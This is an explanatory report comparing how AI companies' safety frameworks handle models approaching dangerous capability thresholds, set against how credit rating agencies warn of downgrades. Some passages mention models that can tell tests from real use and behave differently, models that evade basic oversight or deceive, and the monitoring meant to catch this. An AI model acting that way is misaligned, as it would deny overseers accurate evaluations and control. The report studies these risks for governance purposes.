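# Graded warnings for AI models approaching dangerous capability thresholds

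## Capability thresholds, warnings and cliff effects

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which name the abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous and set out what the company will do if a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards reduce the risk from a capable model by securing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy could run), limiting access to it, and monitoring its use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The three dangers it found most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which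 could make the other dangers arrive sooner.

Models usually approach a threshold gradually, release by release. The people who would have to respond, inside and outside the company, can use that time to prepare if they are warned. Graded warnings use warning levels, which are named states below the threshold that indicate how close the assessors think a model is. The time between a warning and the crossing is its lead time. Warnings can also do damage because people who hear one may act in haste, so much of the design problem is how to help people prepare without rushing them.

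### How companies test for dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on safety commitments, describes the ideal test for biological weapons. Determined people without special training would get some basic equipment, an AI model and the task of producing and releasing a weapon. A control group would get everything except the model, and evaluators would compare how often each group succeeded. This test is impossible to run, so evaluators have to approximate it. They can set volunteers laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but involve a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat with novices, note where the novices need most help, and turn the transcripts into automatic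 tests. When the primer appeared, most evaluators simply asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

Answering test questions is easier than guiding a novice through making a weapon, so a model that fails simple question-based tests is unlikely to be able to provide that guidance. A model that passes may or may not be able to, so these tests work well only as long as models fail them.

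Companies now combine several methods to test their models. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score), red-teaming (experts try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift studies (which compare how people perform with and without the model). The Forum advises developers to judge from all the evidence together, since a single result will rarely be conclusive. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a recent test for which OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The results were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. In another test, the model carried out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow, with benign organisms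 in place of dangerous ones.

Cyberattacks are easier to simulate. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) draw on a test in which AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network, though they note that success in the test is not a direct estimate of success against real targets. The evidence on automating AI research is more like an assessment of whether a model could do the work of a company's staff. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for the company's own research scientists and engineers.

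All of these tests can underestimate a model's abilities if the testers prompt it poorly or give it too few tools, or if its training to refuse harmful requests hides an ability that someone who stole the model could recover. They can also overestimate its abilities if its training data contained similar tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, adds that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when tested.

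### The if-then design

The first frameworks used if-then commitments to set out what developers must do in response to test results. In the general form given by the Carnegie primer, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) applied this to biological weapons. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making one, its developer would have to ensure that no user could get such help and that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If the developer could not control what users did with the model, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and build no further models of that kind until security improved.

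Anthropic (2023) adopted the first policy of this type in the same month, with levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The second level covered models that might supply weapons information no search engine would find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. The policy called for ordinary usage rules and protection against opportunistic attackers for these models. The third level covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. For these, the company promised security that would make theft unlikely for criminals and terrorists and expensive for states. It also promised not to deploy such a model until leading experts had spent many dozens of hours on each topic trying, and failing, to extract dangerous help.

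Part of the appeal was political. As METR argued, people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought the worry premature could both accept a rule that would bind only once the danger appeared. The rule also helped companies plan, because once they knew which safeguards each ability required, they could work out whom to hire and by when. The record on planning is fairly good. Anthropic (2026) later credited the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against weapons-related requests, and the company put the third-level safeguards into effect for the relevant models in May 2025.

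### Why a yes or a no is hard to give

An if-then commitment requires someone to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, but the thresholds are worded so vaguely that two careful assessors could disagree about the same results. Nearly all the biological thresholds depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what that means. Developers must also choose what to compare that help with. In the thresholds that the Forum collected in May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. If the baseline includes earlier AI models and rises with them, each new model can look like a small step. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns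 that this could gradually normalise intolerable risks. It also points out that companies often don't specify whether they are assessing a model's help to a novice or to an expert attacker.

Better wording would not make up for the lack of evidence. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get a firmer answer, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Similarly, in February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said this conclusion was becoming harder to reach with confidence and depended on more subjective assessments than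 it would like.

The verdict can become outdated in other ways too. Users and developers find better prompts and tools for a model after its release, so its practical ability can grow while its weights stay the same. Anthropic at first promised to repeat its tests every three months, then lengthened the interval to six because the shorter one risked rushed work. Safeguards can also change. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) put the same biology questions to models repeatedly over about a month. Most results were stable, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless questions to about 57%. This change made the model more useful and isn't evidence about how it handles dangerous requests, but it shows that behaviour measured at launch may not last.

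Safeguards are also slow to build. Anthropic was preparing its third-level measures in September 2023 and activated them twenty months later. It may not have needed them sooner, but a company that started work only after an evaluation found that its model had crossed the threshold would have a dangerous model without adequate protection until the safeguards were ready. Anthropic also cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security able to withstand the most capable state attackers is not currently possible.

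A single test result can also have serious consequences. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, if a model tested positive and the matching safeguards were not in place, training would stop while staff analysed the result. If the model had already passed the next level, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive and head of security would convene to decide whether to delete them. These consequences give people inside a company a strong reason to look for a milder reading of a test, and Anterola and colleagues note that outsiders can hardly check, since companies often rely on internal tests. Erring towards caution also has drawbacks, and METR worried in 2023 about evaluations that would constantly raise false alarms. A false alarm is a warning that lapses, or that its issuer withdraws, without the model crossing the threshold.

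When Anthropic has been unsure whether a model crosses a threshold, it has applied the stronger safeguards anyway. That is a sensible way to protect its own models, but by its own account, its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. OpenAI took a different course in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that preliminary evidence suggested a forthcoming model "may meet" the company's highest cyber threshold. This was in effect a warning, issued before OpenAI had determined whether the model met the threshold.

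### Credit ratings and the cliff effect

Financial markets have long experience with such statements. Credit rating agencies, the largest of which are S&P Global Ratings, Moody's and Fitch, publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. These opinions take the form of grades, which on S&P's scale run from AAA down to D for default. The most important line separates BBB−, the lowest investment grade, from BB+, the highest speculative grade. Borrowers just above and just below it differ only modestly in risk, but many insurers and investment funds limit how much speculative-grade debt they hold, and some loan contracts give lenders new rights once a borrower drops below the line. A downgrade across it can therefore set off sales and demands for repayment. Doubts about a borrower tend to build gradually, so the agencies often announce that a grade is likely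 to change before they change it. This gives the borrower time to raise money and its investors time to sell without a rush.

The comparison with credit ratings has limits. AI companies mostly test their own models, unlike rating agencies, which grade debt issued by others. A borrower can also regain a lost rating, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its weights have been leaked or released.

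Both cases are exposed to a cliff effect, in which a small change in a score or grade causes a large, sudden change in consequences. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 70 on a 100-point test. It has no obligations for a model that scores 69, but for one that scores 71 it must lock down the weights, vet users, monitor constantly and perhaps halt training, all at once. If the test is a little noisy, chance can decide which of these outcomes applies. Suppose the test's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. A model whose true score is 69 will then score 70 or above in about 37% of runs, and a model whose true score is 71 will score below 70 just as often.

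A more precise test would narrow the range in which chance determines whether a model is placed above the threshold, but the jump in duties would stay as large. To reduce the jump, the company has to spread the duties over several levels. Each extra level adds a threshold for people to argue about, but fewer duties depend on each one.

### What the signal means, what follows, who hears it

The designer of a warning has to decide three separate things: what the signal means, what follows from it, and who receives it. "This model could cross the threshold within six months" and "we cannot rule out that this model has crossed it" are different claims that require different evidence. The signal might lead to no action, a closer review, a duty to start building safeguards, or a halt. It might go to a few members of staff, a government office, other developers, or everybody.

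The if-then design largely combined what a warning means with what follows from it, since crossing a threshold meant that certain safeguards were required. With credit ratings, by contrast, the agency decides what a grade means and publishes it, but lenders, funds and regulators decide what follows. An opinion the agency intended as modest can therefore have drastic consequences that the agency never chose. The same could happen to an AI warning if customers or legislators wrote it into their contracts and laws.

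A warning can provoke different overreactions depending on who hears it. Company staff might halt a training run, deploy half-tested safeguards, or rush out a release before the final assessment. Rivals might speed up their own development. METR wrote in 2023 that cautious developers could slow down while incautious ones pressed ahead, and the Carnegie primer suggests that early commitments include an escape clause for a developer about to be overtaken by a less scrupulous competitor. With such a clause, one company's warning could give another a reason to drop its commitments.

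A government might order a model offline overnight, take control of it, or demand early access for its own intelligence services. Customers who had built a business on the model could abandon it in a panic, or lose it without notice. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a gentler plan for a deployed model that proved more capable than the tests had shown. The company would stop adding new customers and work out the minimum extra safeguards needed to keep serving existing ones. Investors might sell, or lenders might refuse to fund new data centres, but they might instead read the warning as proof of a powerful product and press for a quick launch.

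A public warning would also show attackers which model was worth the effort, and possibly that its stronger safeguards were not yet in place. Some would try to extract dangerous help before the company tightened its controls. Others would try to steal the weights, which, as the Carnegie Endowment primer notes, could give an advantage to anyone willing to run the stolen model with few precautions.

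## What AI companies' frameworks say before a threshold is reached

Most of the rules in AI companies' safety frameworks apply once a model has crossed a capability threshold. Companies have revised their rules for models approaching a threshold several times since 2023. Some set an alert threshold slightly below the capability threshold. Some add a lower threshold with lighter requirements, or promise to act on a forecast. Companies keep most of the resulting signals internal.

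### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most detailed procedure for models approaching a threshold. Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation of people; and speeding up or automating AI research.

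The company assesses each new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it to outsiders, though it can make an exception for a small release to trusted testers. Its main evidence comes from early warning evaluations, which test for specific ways the model could contribute to harm. Evaluators try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, to learn what people could build with it as well as what it does unaided. For AI research, the company may also consider how much its models are speeding up its own work. For most dangers, it has to allow for outsiders who try much harder than its evaluators to draw out an ability, but it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to automate AI research.

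The alert threshold is set "marginally earlier" than the Critical level, to catch a model that could reach that level before the next full assessment. It can rest on test results, expert judgement or other information. In the 100-point test imagined earlier, with the capability threshold at 70, suppose that models gain five points between assessments. A model that scores 66 will probably pass 70 by the next assessment and one that scores 64 probably won't, so the alert threshold should be about 65. If progress speeds up to ten points between assessments, a model at 64 will reach 74 by the next one, and the safety buffer, the distance between the two thresholds, will be too small. Google DeepMind may then move the alert threshold or test more often.

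When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the Critical level and how much risk it poses, with help from internal and outside experts where needed. They use the findings to write a response plan, which usually consists mainly of applying safeguards. The framework's glossary describes the plan as preparation for future models, so an alert concerns the next model at least as much as the current one.

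Under Google DeepMind's framework, the plan can also be to move the alert threshold, provided the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. This option is useful because an early test may prove too easy, so that models pass it while failing at the harder steps that matter. If the threshold stayed where it was, every later model would set off the alert and staff would learn nothing from it. But a company could also move the threshold to silence a correct alert, and the framework does not commit the company to publishing the old setting, the new one or the reason for the change.

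A model can also improve between releases, so after each round of further training Google DeepMind checks whether the new version is so much more capable that the earlier judgement of acceptable risk may no longer hold. Staff look at general benchmarks and at facts such as the model's size and origin, and may run a lighter set of early warning evaluations. If the gain is large enough, they do another full assessment before releasing the new version to outside users.

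Anthropic once tried to give its buffer an exact size, measured in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Its 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase, and for tests sensitive enough to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would have about a sixth of the dangerous amount of effective compute. By the next round of tests it would have four times as much, or about two-thirds of the dangerous amount, so the tests would catch it before it became dangerous.

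For this buffer to work, staff had to know which results on current tests would indicate that a model with six times the effective compute would be dangerous. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its existing techniques. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. The company thought this posed little risk while abilities grew fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

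Anthropic removed the numerical buffer in October 2024. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say precisely what buffer a company should require. Staff would instead estimate informally how more computing power and further research would affect a model's performance on the same tasks. The 2024 version also required staff to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, since tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or be stricter than the threshold. Anthropic still wanted a margin, but the size of that margin now depended on how convincing the case was.

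### Lower thresholds with lighter duties

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. The Critical level for biological and similar weapons describes a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The Tracked level covers the same people and type of scenario, but with a material risk of less damaging attacks. The framework does not quantify "significant" or "severe", so assessors have to judge the boundary between them.

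The other Tracked level covers stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment and evade basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. The company then periodically assesses the risk of the model acting against its developers' intentions, including in risky uses inside Google, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If that risk is unacceptable, staff add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

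Models at either type of level go through a similar process. Staff develop and test safeguards and estimate the remaining risk, which a governance body has to accept before the company releases the model externally. At a Critical level, the process also includes a safety case, which is an argument that others can assess for why the safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security for the weights of models at a Critical level, using a scale developed by RAND. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, it recommends what it calls level 2+, which covers insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for those that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. These are recommendations,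 and the company can accept weaker security if, for instance, comparable models elsewhere have no better protection.

Reaching a Tracked level means that a smaller harm is possible now, whereas reaching an alert threshold means that a larger harm may be possible soon. After a model reaches the Tracked level for biology, its successors could stay there for years. Still, the lower and higher levels are based on closely related abilities, so reaching the lower one is some evidence of progress towards the higher one. The company will also have built and tested some of the relevant safeguards by the time it needs stronger ones.

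Anthropic created a lower step by converting an existing threshold. Its 2023 policy treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. By October 2024 the company had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for them. It kept the test but turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, staff would evaluate it further and speed up their preparation of stronger safeguards. The autonomy evaluations at the time were based on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The checkpoint had a similar effect to an alert threshold, although Anthropic had not designed it as one.

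Anthropic had a similar arrangement for AI research in 2025. It had added a single threshold in 2024, which it split in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model crossed the lower threshold, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing aims of its own and explain how it had reduced them. When Anthropic found it hard to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold, it began to write reports on these risks for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting to establish whether the model had crossed it.

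Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect from July 2026, has a single threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress and seems likely to increase it further. Anthropic writes that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards, but the policy doesn't add any. The 2025 split had provided an earlier threshold, but the company had found it hard to measure.

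OpenAI has reduced its number of levels. Its first framework, published in December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, a model had to be rated medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to develop it further. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the terms "low" and "medium" because the company had not used them in its work. The two remaining thresholds, high and critical, correspond to specific operational commitments, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

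In OpenAI's framework, a model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a High model could help a novice make a known weapon, while a Critical one could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

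OpenAI's requirements take effect at different stages. A model rated High needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. If the danger is in cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI has not yet specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, and its framework calls for halting further development until it has.

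OpenAI's framework has no named level between High and Critical. A model that has barely reached High has the same rating as one that is almost Critical, although a small further gain would require OpenAI to stop developing the second. The framework softens this abrupt change in requirements mainly for AI self-improvement, where a model is High if it helps OpenAI's research as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI describes this as an earlier milestone, by which it needs to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety and security that Critical capability will require. High capability thus serves as a warning level for Critical capability, as well as a threshold with its own duties.

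A lower level reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document has three tiers for most dangers. In biology and cybersecurity, the second and third closely follow High and Critical. The first covers models that offer little beyond what is publicly available, and some that give experts minor help in biology or attackers material help with known methods. This tier would be a natural place for a warning, but OpenAI attaches no separate safeguards to it. The tiers for loss of control are more tentative. They range from a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations to one for which monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control.

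Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, include early warnings in their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The framework sets red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings, creating three zones. In the green zone, developers can deploy a model as usual while continuing to monitor it. In the yellow zone, they should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both. Crossing a yellow line already calls for a more cautious release, whereas Google DeepMind's alert threshold starts an assessment, after which the company decides what to do.

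### When a company cannot rule a threshold out

OpenAI tests models in two stages because automated tests are better at ruling out that a model has crossed a capability threshold than at confirming that it has. Before running the automated tests, OpenAI chooses scores, called indicative thresholds, that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. If the model stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group can conclude that no further action is needed. Otherwise, it can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, outside evaluators run their own tests, or volunteers carry out laboratory work. The group can also order a deep dive when the automated tests suggest that a model is nearing Critical capability.

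OpenAI's indicative threshold triggers a closer review, as Google DeepMind's alert threshold does. But OpenAI sets it to detect models that may already have crossed the capability threshold, so it does not by itself provide lead time. Where OpenAI wants a margin for error, it has treated a model as having crossed the capability threshold simply because it couldn't rule this out. The Preparedness Framework has no name for that condition, although OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used it as the basis for a public announcement.

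Treating an uncertain case as if the model had crossed the threshold does little to help anyone prepare, because all the safeguards become necessary as soon as the company is no longer confident that the model is below it. It also obscures whether the company has found strong evidence of danger or just no longer has enough evidence of safety. People outside the company need to know which, because a lack of evidence may call for better tests more than for emergency measures.

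Anthropic had the same difficulty with the zone of ambiguity in biology, which was one reason it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Until then, the company had kept to the if-then design, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Since rewriting its framework, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do at each threshold. It argues that a single developer cannot control the overall risk, and that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. It has also stopped writing fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels because it found them too rigid. It now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It uses the old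 safety levels only as labels for the protections it already has.

Regular reports have partly replaced fixed levels. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report sets out the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. In it, Anthropic must discuss whether it believes its models have crossed any thresholds and, if it does, explain why the benefits justify the risks. A separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists the company's goals for improving its safeguards, and Anthropic reports publicly on whether it has met them.

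The schedule lets readers learn about a danger before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This duty extends to some models that the company uses only internally, which is more useful for warning because outsiders could learn about a new danger before the model is on sale. If Anthropic determines that such a model could pose risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

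Risk Reports can describe uncertainty better than a yes-or-no judgment can, but they work poorly as warnings. They are long and give no named status that changes from one report to the next, so readers have to compare two reports to see whether a model family has moved closer to a threshold. Publishing a report also doesn't oblige the company to take any particular action. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should follow. A full outside review is required only once a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, unless the trust that oversees the company asks for one earlier.

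One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that relevant abilities and tendencies might change abruptly as models get larger. A model could then pass from apparently safe to dangerous between two regular reports. The rule on extra analyses would help only if staff noticed the change in time.

### Forecasts of a crossing

Some thresholds describe events that people can confirm only afterwards. Google DeepMind's Critical level for accelerating research requires that a model has already helped speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Anyone who waited for firm evidence of this would miss the period when preparation was most useful. The alert threshold is meant to address this problem, but the framework doesn't specify how early in the acceleration the alert should come.

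OpenAI uses two measures for Critical self-improvement, and meeting either is enough. What it calls the leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is an improvement equivalent to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The leading indicator could reveal the danger before the lagging one is met, but it depends on a judgement about what counts as a superhuman researcher. A speed-up is easier to demonstrate once it has lasted for months.

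Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as met if the company either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Because a forecast can count as a crossing, there is less room for a separate warning that a crossing is near. This allows more time to act, but outsiders can no longer tell from a crossing whether the dangerous ability exists yet.

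OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards if a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, before it formally decides what the model is capable of. It says that models its staff forecast will reach Critical capability need extreme caution and extra safeguards during development. These are the clearest provisions in any of the three companies' frameworks for acting before a formal decision. But the framework gives no probability, period or method for these forecasts, so a reader might call both a 30% chance within a year and a 90% chance within a month "likely".

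The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to define tiers for the large-scale risks of their most capable models. The tiers must be measurable, be defined in terms of the models' abilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also estimate when they reasonably expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with their assumptions and uncertainties.

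Such an estimate comes closer than any alert threshold to giving the lead time. Signatories must also outline which safeguards each tier would require, so a regulator can compare the expected date with how prepared the company is. But the estimate doesn't trigger any work by itself, and if the company has no particular model in mind, it may rest on forecasts about a whole family of future models. Under a separate rule in the Code, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable.

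### Who would learn of the signal

A company can fully follow its rules for models approaching a threshold without telling anyone outside the company. Google DeepMind aims to share information with government authorities if a model has reached a Critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. This excludes models that have only triggered an alert and Critical models whose safeguards the company considers adequate. Google DeepMind may also inform other organisations, but does not commit to doing so.

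OpenAI promises to publish test results and the reasoning behind its decisions for major deployments. These publications can show that a released model came close to a threshold, but the promise doesn't require OpenAI to disclose that an unreleased model is likely to cross one. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI law, receives signatories' full frameworks, including the timeline estimates, but the public may see only a summary. OpenAI's public summary contains the risk tiers but no dates for reaching them.

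The following table compares the signals. "Public" refers to what the rules promise, since a company can always choose to announce more.

| Signal | Evidence needed | Action it starts | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: alert threshold | Test results, expert judgement or other signs that a model could reach a Critical level before the next assessment | Assessment of how close the model is, then a response plan, which may move the alert threshold | No promise to publish |
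| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | A finding that the model could cause significant harm, or could evade basic oversight | Proportionate safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk | No promise to announce it |
| Anthropic: autonomy checkpoint (2024) | Tests of autonomous ability | More evaluations and faster preparation of safeguards | Overviews of past capability reports |
| Anthropic: Risk Report (since 2026) | Evidence on abilities, behaviour and safeguards | No fixed action; company leaders decide | Yes, with redactions |
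| OpenAI: indicative threshold | A score on automated tests, chosen in advance | Review by the Safety Advisory Group, possibly with a deep dive | Test results for major deployments |
| OpenAI: model "likely to cross" | A forecast, with no stated probability or period | Work on safeguards before a formal verdict | No promise to announce it |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI: yellow line | An early warning indicator for a particular danger | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | The lines are public |
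| EU Code: timeline estimate | A forecast with its assumptions and uncertainties | None by itself | Goes to the AI Office; the public summary may omit it |

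## How credit rating agencies warn of a likely downgrade

Credit rating agencies publish two kinds of warning that come close to stating how likely a rating is to change, and by when. An outlook gives the likely direction of a borrower's rating over the next year or two. A watch means the agency is reviewing a rating and may change it within months. S&P calls its version CreditWatch, Fitch calls it a Rating Watch, and Moody's calls it a review and keeps a "Watchlist" of those ratings. None of the AI companies' frameworks includes a commitment to give the public a named warning that states how likely a model is to cross a threshold, and by when.

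Both signals are separate from the grade, so a borrower with a very high grade can have a negative outlook, and one rated far below investment grade can have a positive outlook. The agencies use these signals because they want their grades to be stable, and stable grades tend to be late to reflect changes in credit risk.

### What an outlook means

An S&P outlook can be positive, negative, stable or, if the rating could go either way, developing. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines the outlook as covering up to two years for investment-grade borrowers and up to one year for speculative-grade ones, whose finances are more volatile and who are at greater risk of trouble refinancing their debt. Fitch's outlooks cover one to two years. Fitch usually gives no outlook to borrowers rated CCC or below, because their ratings are too volatile for an outlook to be of much use to investors. Moody's refers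 only to "the medium term".

The agencies also define outlooks differently. According to Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024), an outlook reflects a trend that has not yet gone far enough, or lasted long enough, to change the rating but may do so if it continues. Fitch can also revise an outlook because several possible events, none of which would justify a watch by itself, together make a rating change more likely. S&P bases the rating on what it thinks will most likely happen to the borrower, and uses the outlook to show which way the rating might move if that expectation is wrong. S&P can therefore assign a negative outlook while still expecting the rating to stay the same.

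In a recent example, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's AA− rating from stable to negative in October 2026 because of the company's spending on AI. S&P expected capital spending of $140 billion in 2026 and more than $225 billion in 2027. It thought Meta's debt could rise from about a tenth of a year's earnings in 2025 to more than a full year's earnings in 2027. A downgrade of one step would still leave Meta well within investment grade. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) explained that a downgrade was possible over the next two years but that S&P was not considering one at the time, yet it also called the outlook change a "downgrade decision". Readers can easily mistake a warning for the event it warns about, even when they have the definition in front of them.

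### What a watch means and how it ends

Agencies usually assign an outlook because of a trend and a watch because of an event, such as a merger, a referendum or a regulator's decision. S&P uses CreditWatch when it needs more information to judge the event's effect on the rating, or when it expects to change the rating soon but hasn't decided by how much. It can also put a whole group of ratings on CreditWatch after changing its own methods. A rating has no outlook while it is on watch.

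S&P normally resolves a watch within 90 days, though it may wait longer for the outcome of a merger or other event. S&P Global Ratings' *Use Of CreditWatch And Outlooks* (2009) calls for interim updates on these longer watches. According to Moody's Investors Service's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023), reviews usually take 30 to 90 days but can last 90 to 180 days or more if the result depends on an event that Moody's cannot control. Fitch sets no general deadline, but it must review a watch and publish a commentary every six months, unless it has already said that the watch will end with a particular event. KBRA, a smaller agency, promises in *Rating outlook and watch* to make "reasonable efforts" to conclude or update a watch within 90 days. These rules make it harder for an agency to keep a borrower on watch indefinitely without explaining why.

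A watch can end with an upgrade, a downgrade or no change. Moody's calls the last outcome a confirmation and announces it publicly, so investors learn that the review is over. To keep borrowers from escaping a bad result by dropping out, Fitch's rules forbid withdrawing a rating to forestall a rating action, and Fitch normally has to resolve a watch before or at the same time as it withdraws the rating.

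A rating can change by more than one notch at the end of a watch, and S&P publishes the range of possible ratings when it can. The kinds of events that lead to watches can change a rating by several notches. In March 2026, for example, S&P Global Ratings (2026) reported that it had raised SPX Flow, an American manufacturer, six notches from B to BBB after ITT bought the company.

Agencies distinguish watches from routine checks. When Moody's Ratings (2025) completed a periodic review of Finland's ratings, it said the announcement did not indicate whether a rating change was likely. Fitch has a separate status, "Under Criteria Observation", for ratings that might change because Fitch has revised its methods. This lets investors see whether the borrower has changed or only the way Fitch measures it. Fitch has six months to apply the new method, and it may use a watch instead if it expects the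 method to move a rating in a particular direction.

### Changes without a warning

All three agencies can change a rating without first announcing a negative outlook or a watch. Hunter, in *Richard Hunter explains ... Ratings*, says that watches are meant to reduce "bolt from the blue" rating actions, but the agencies don't promise to eliminate them. If S&P learns of a sudden change and can assess it immediately, it changes the rating at once rather than signaling first, because investors would in the meantime be relying on a rating that S&P no longer believed.

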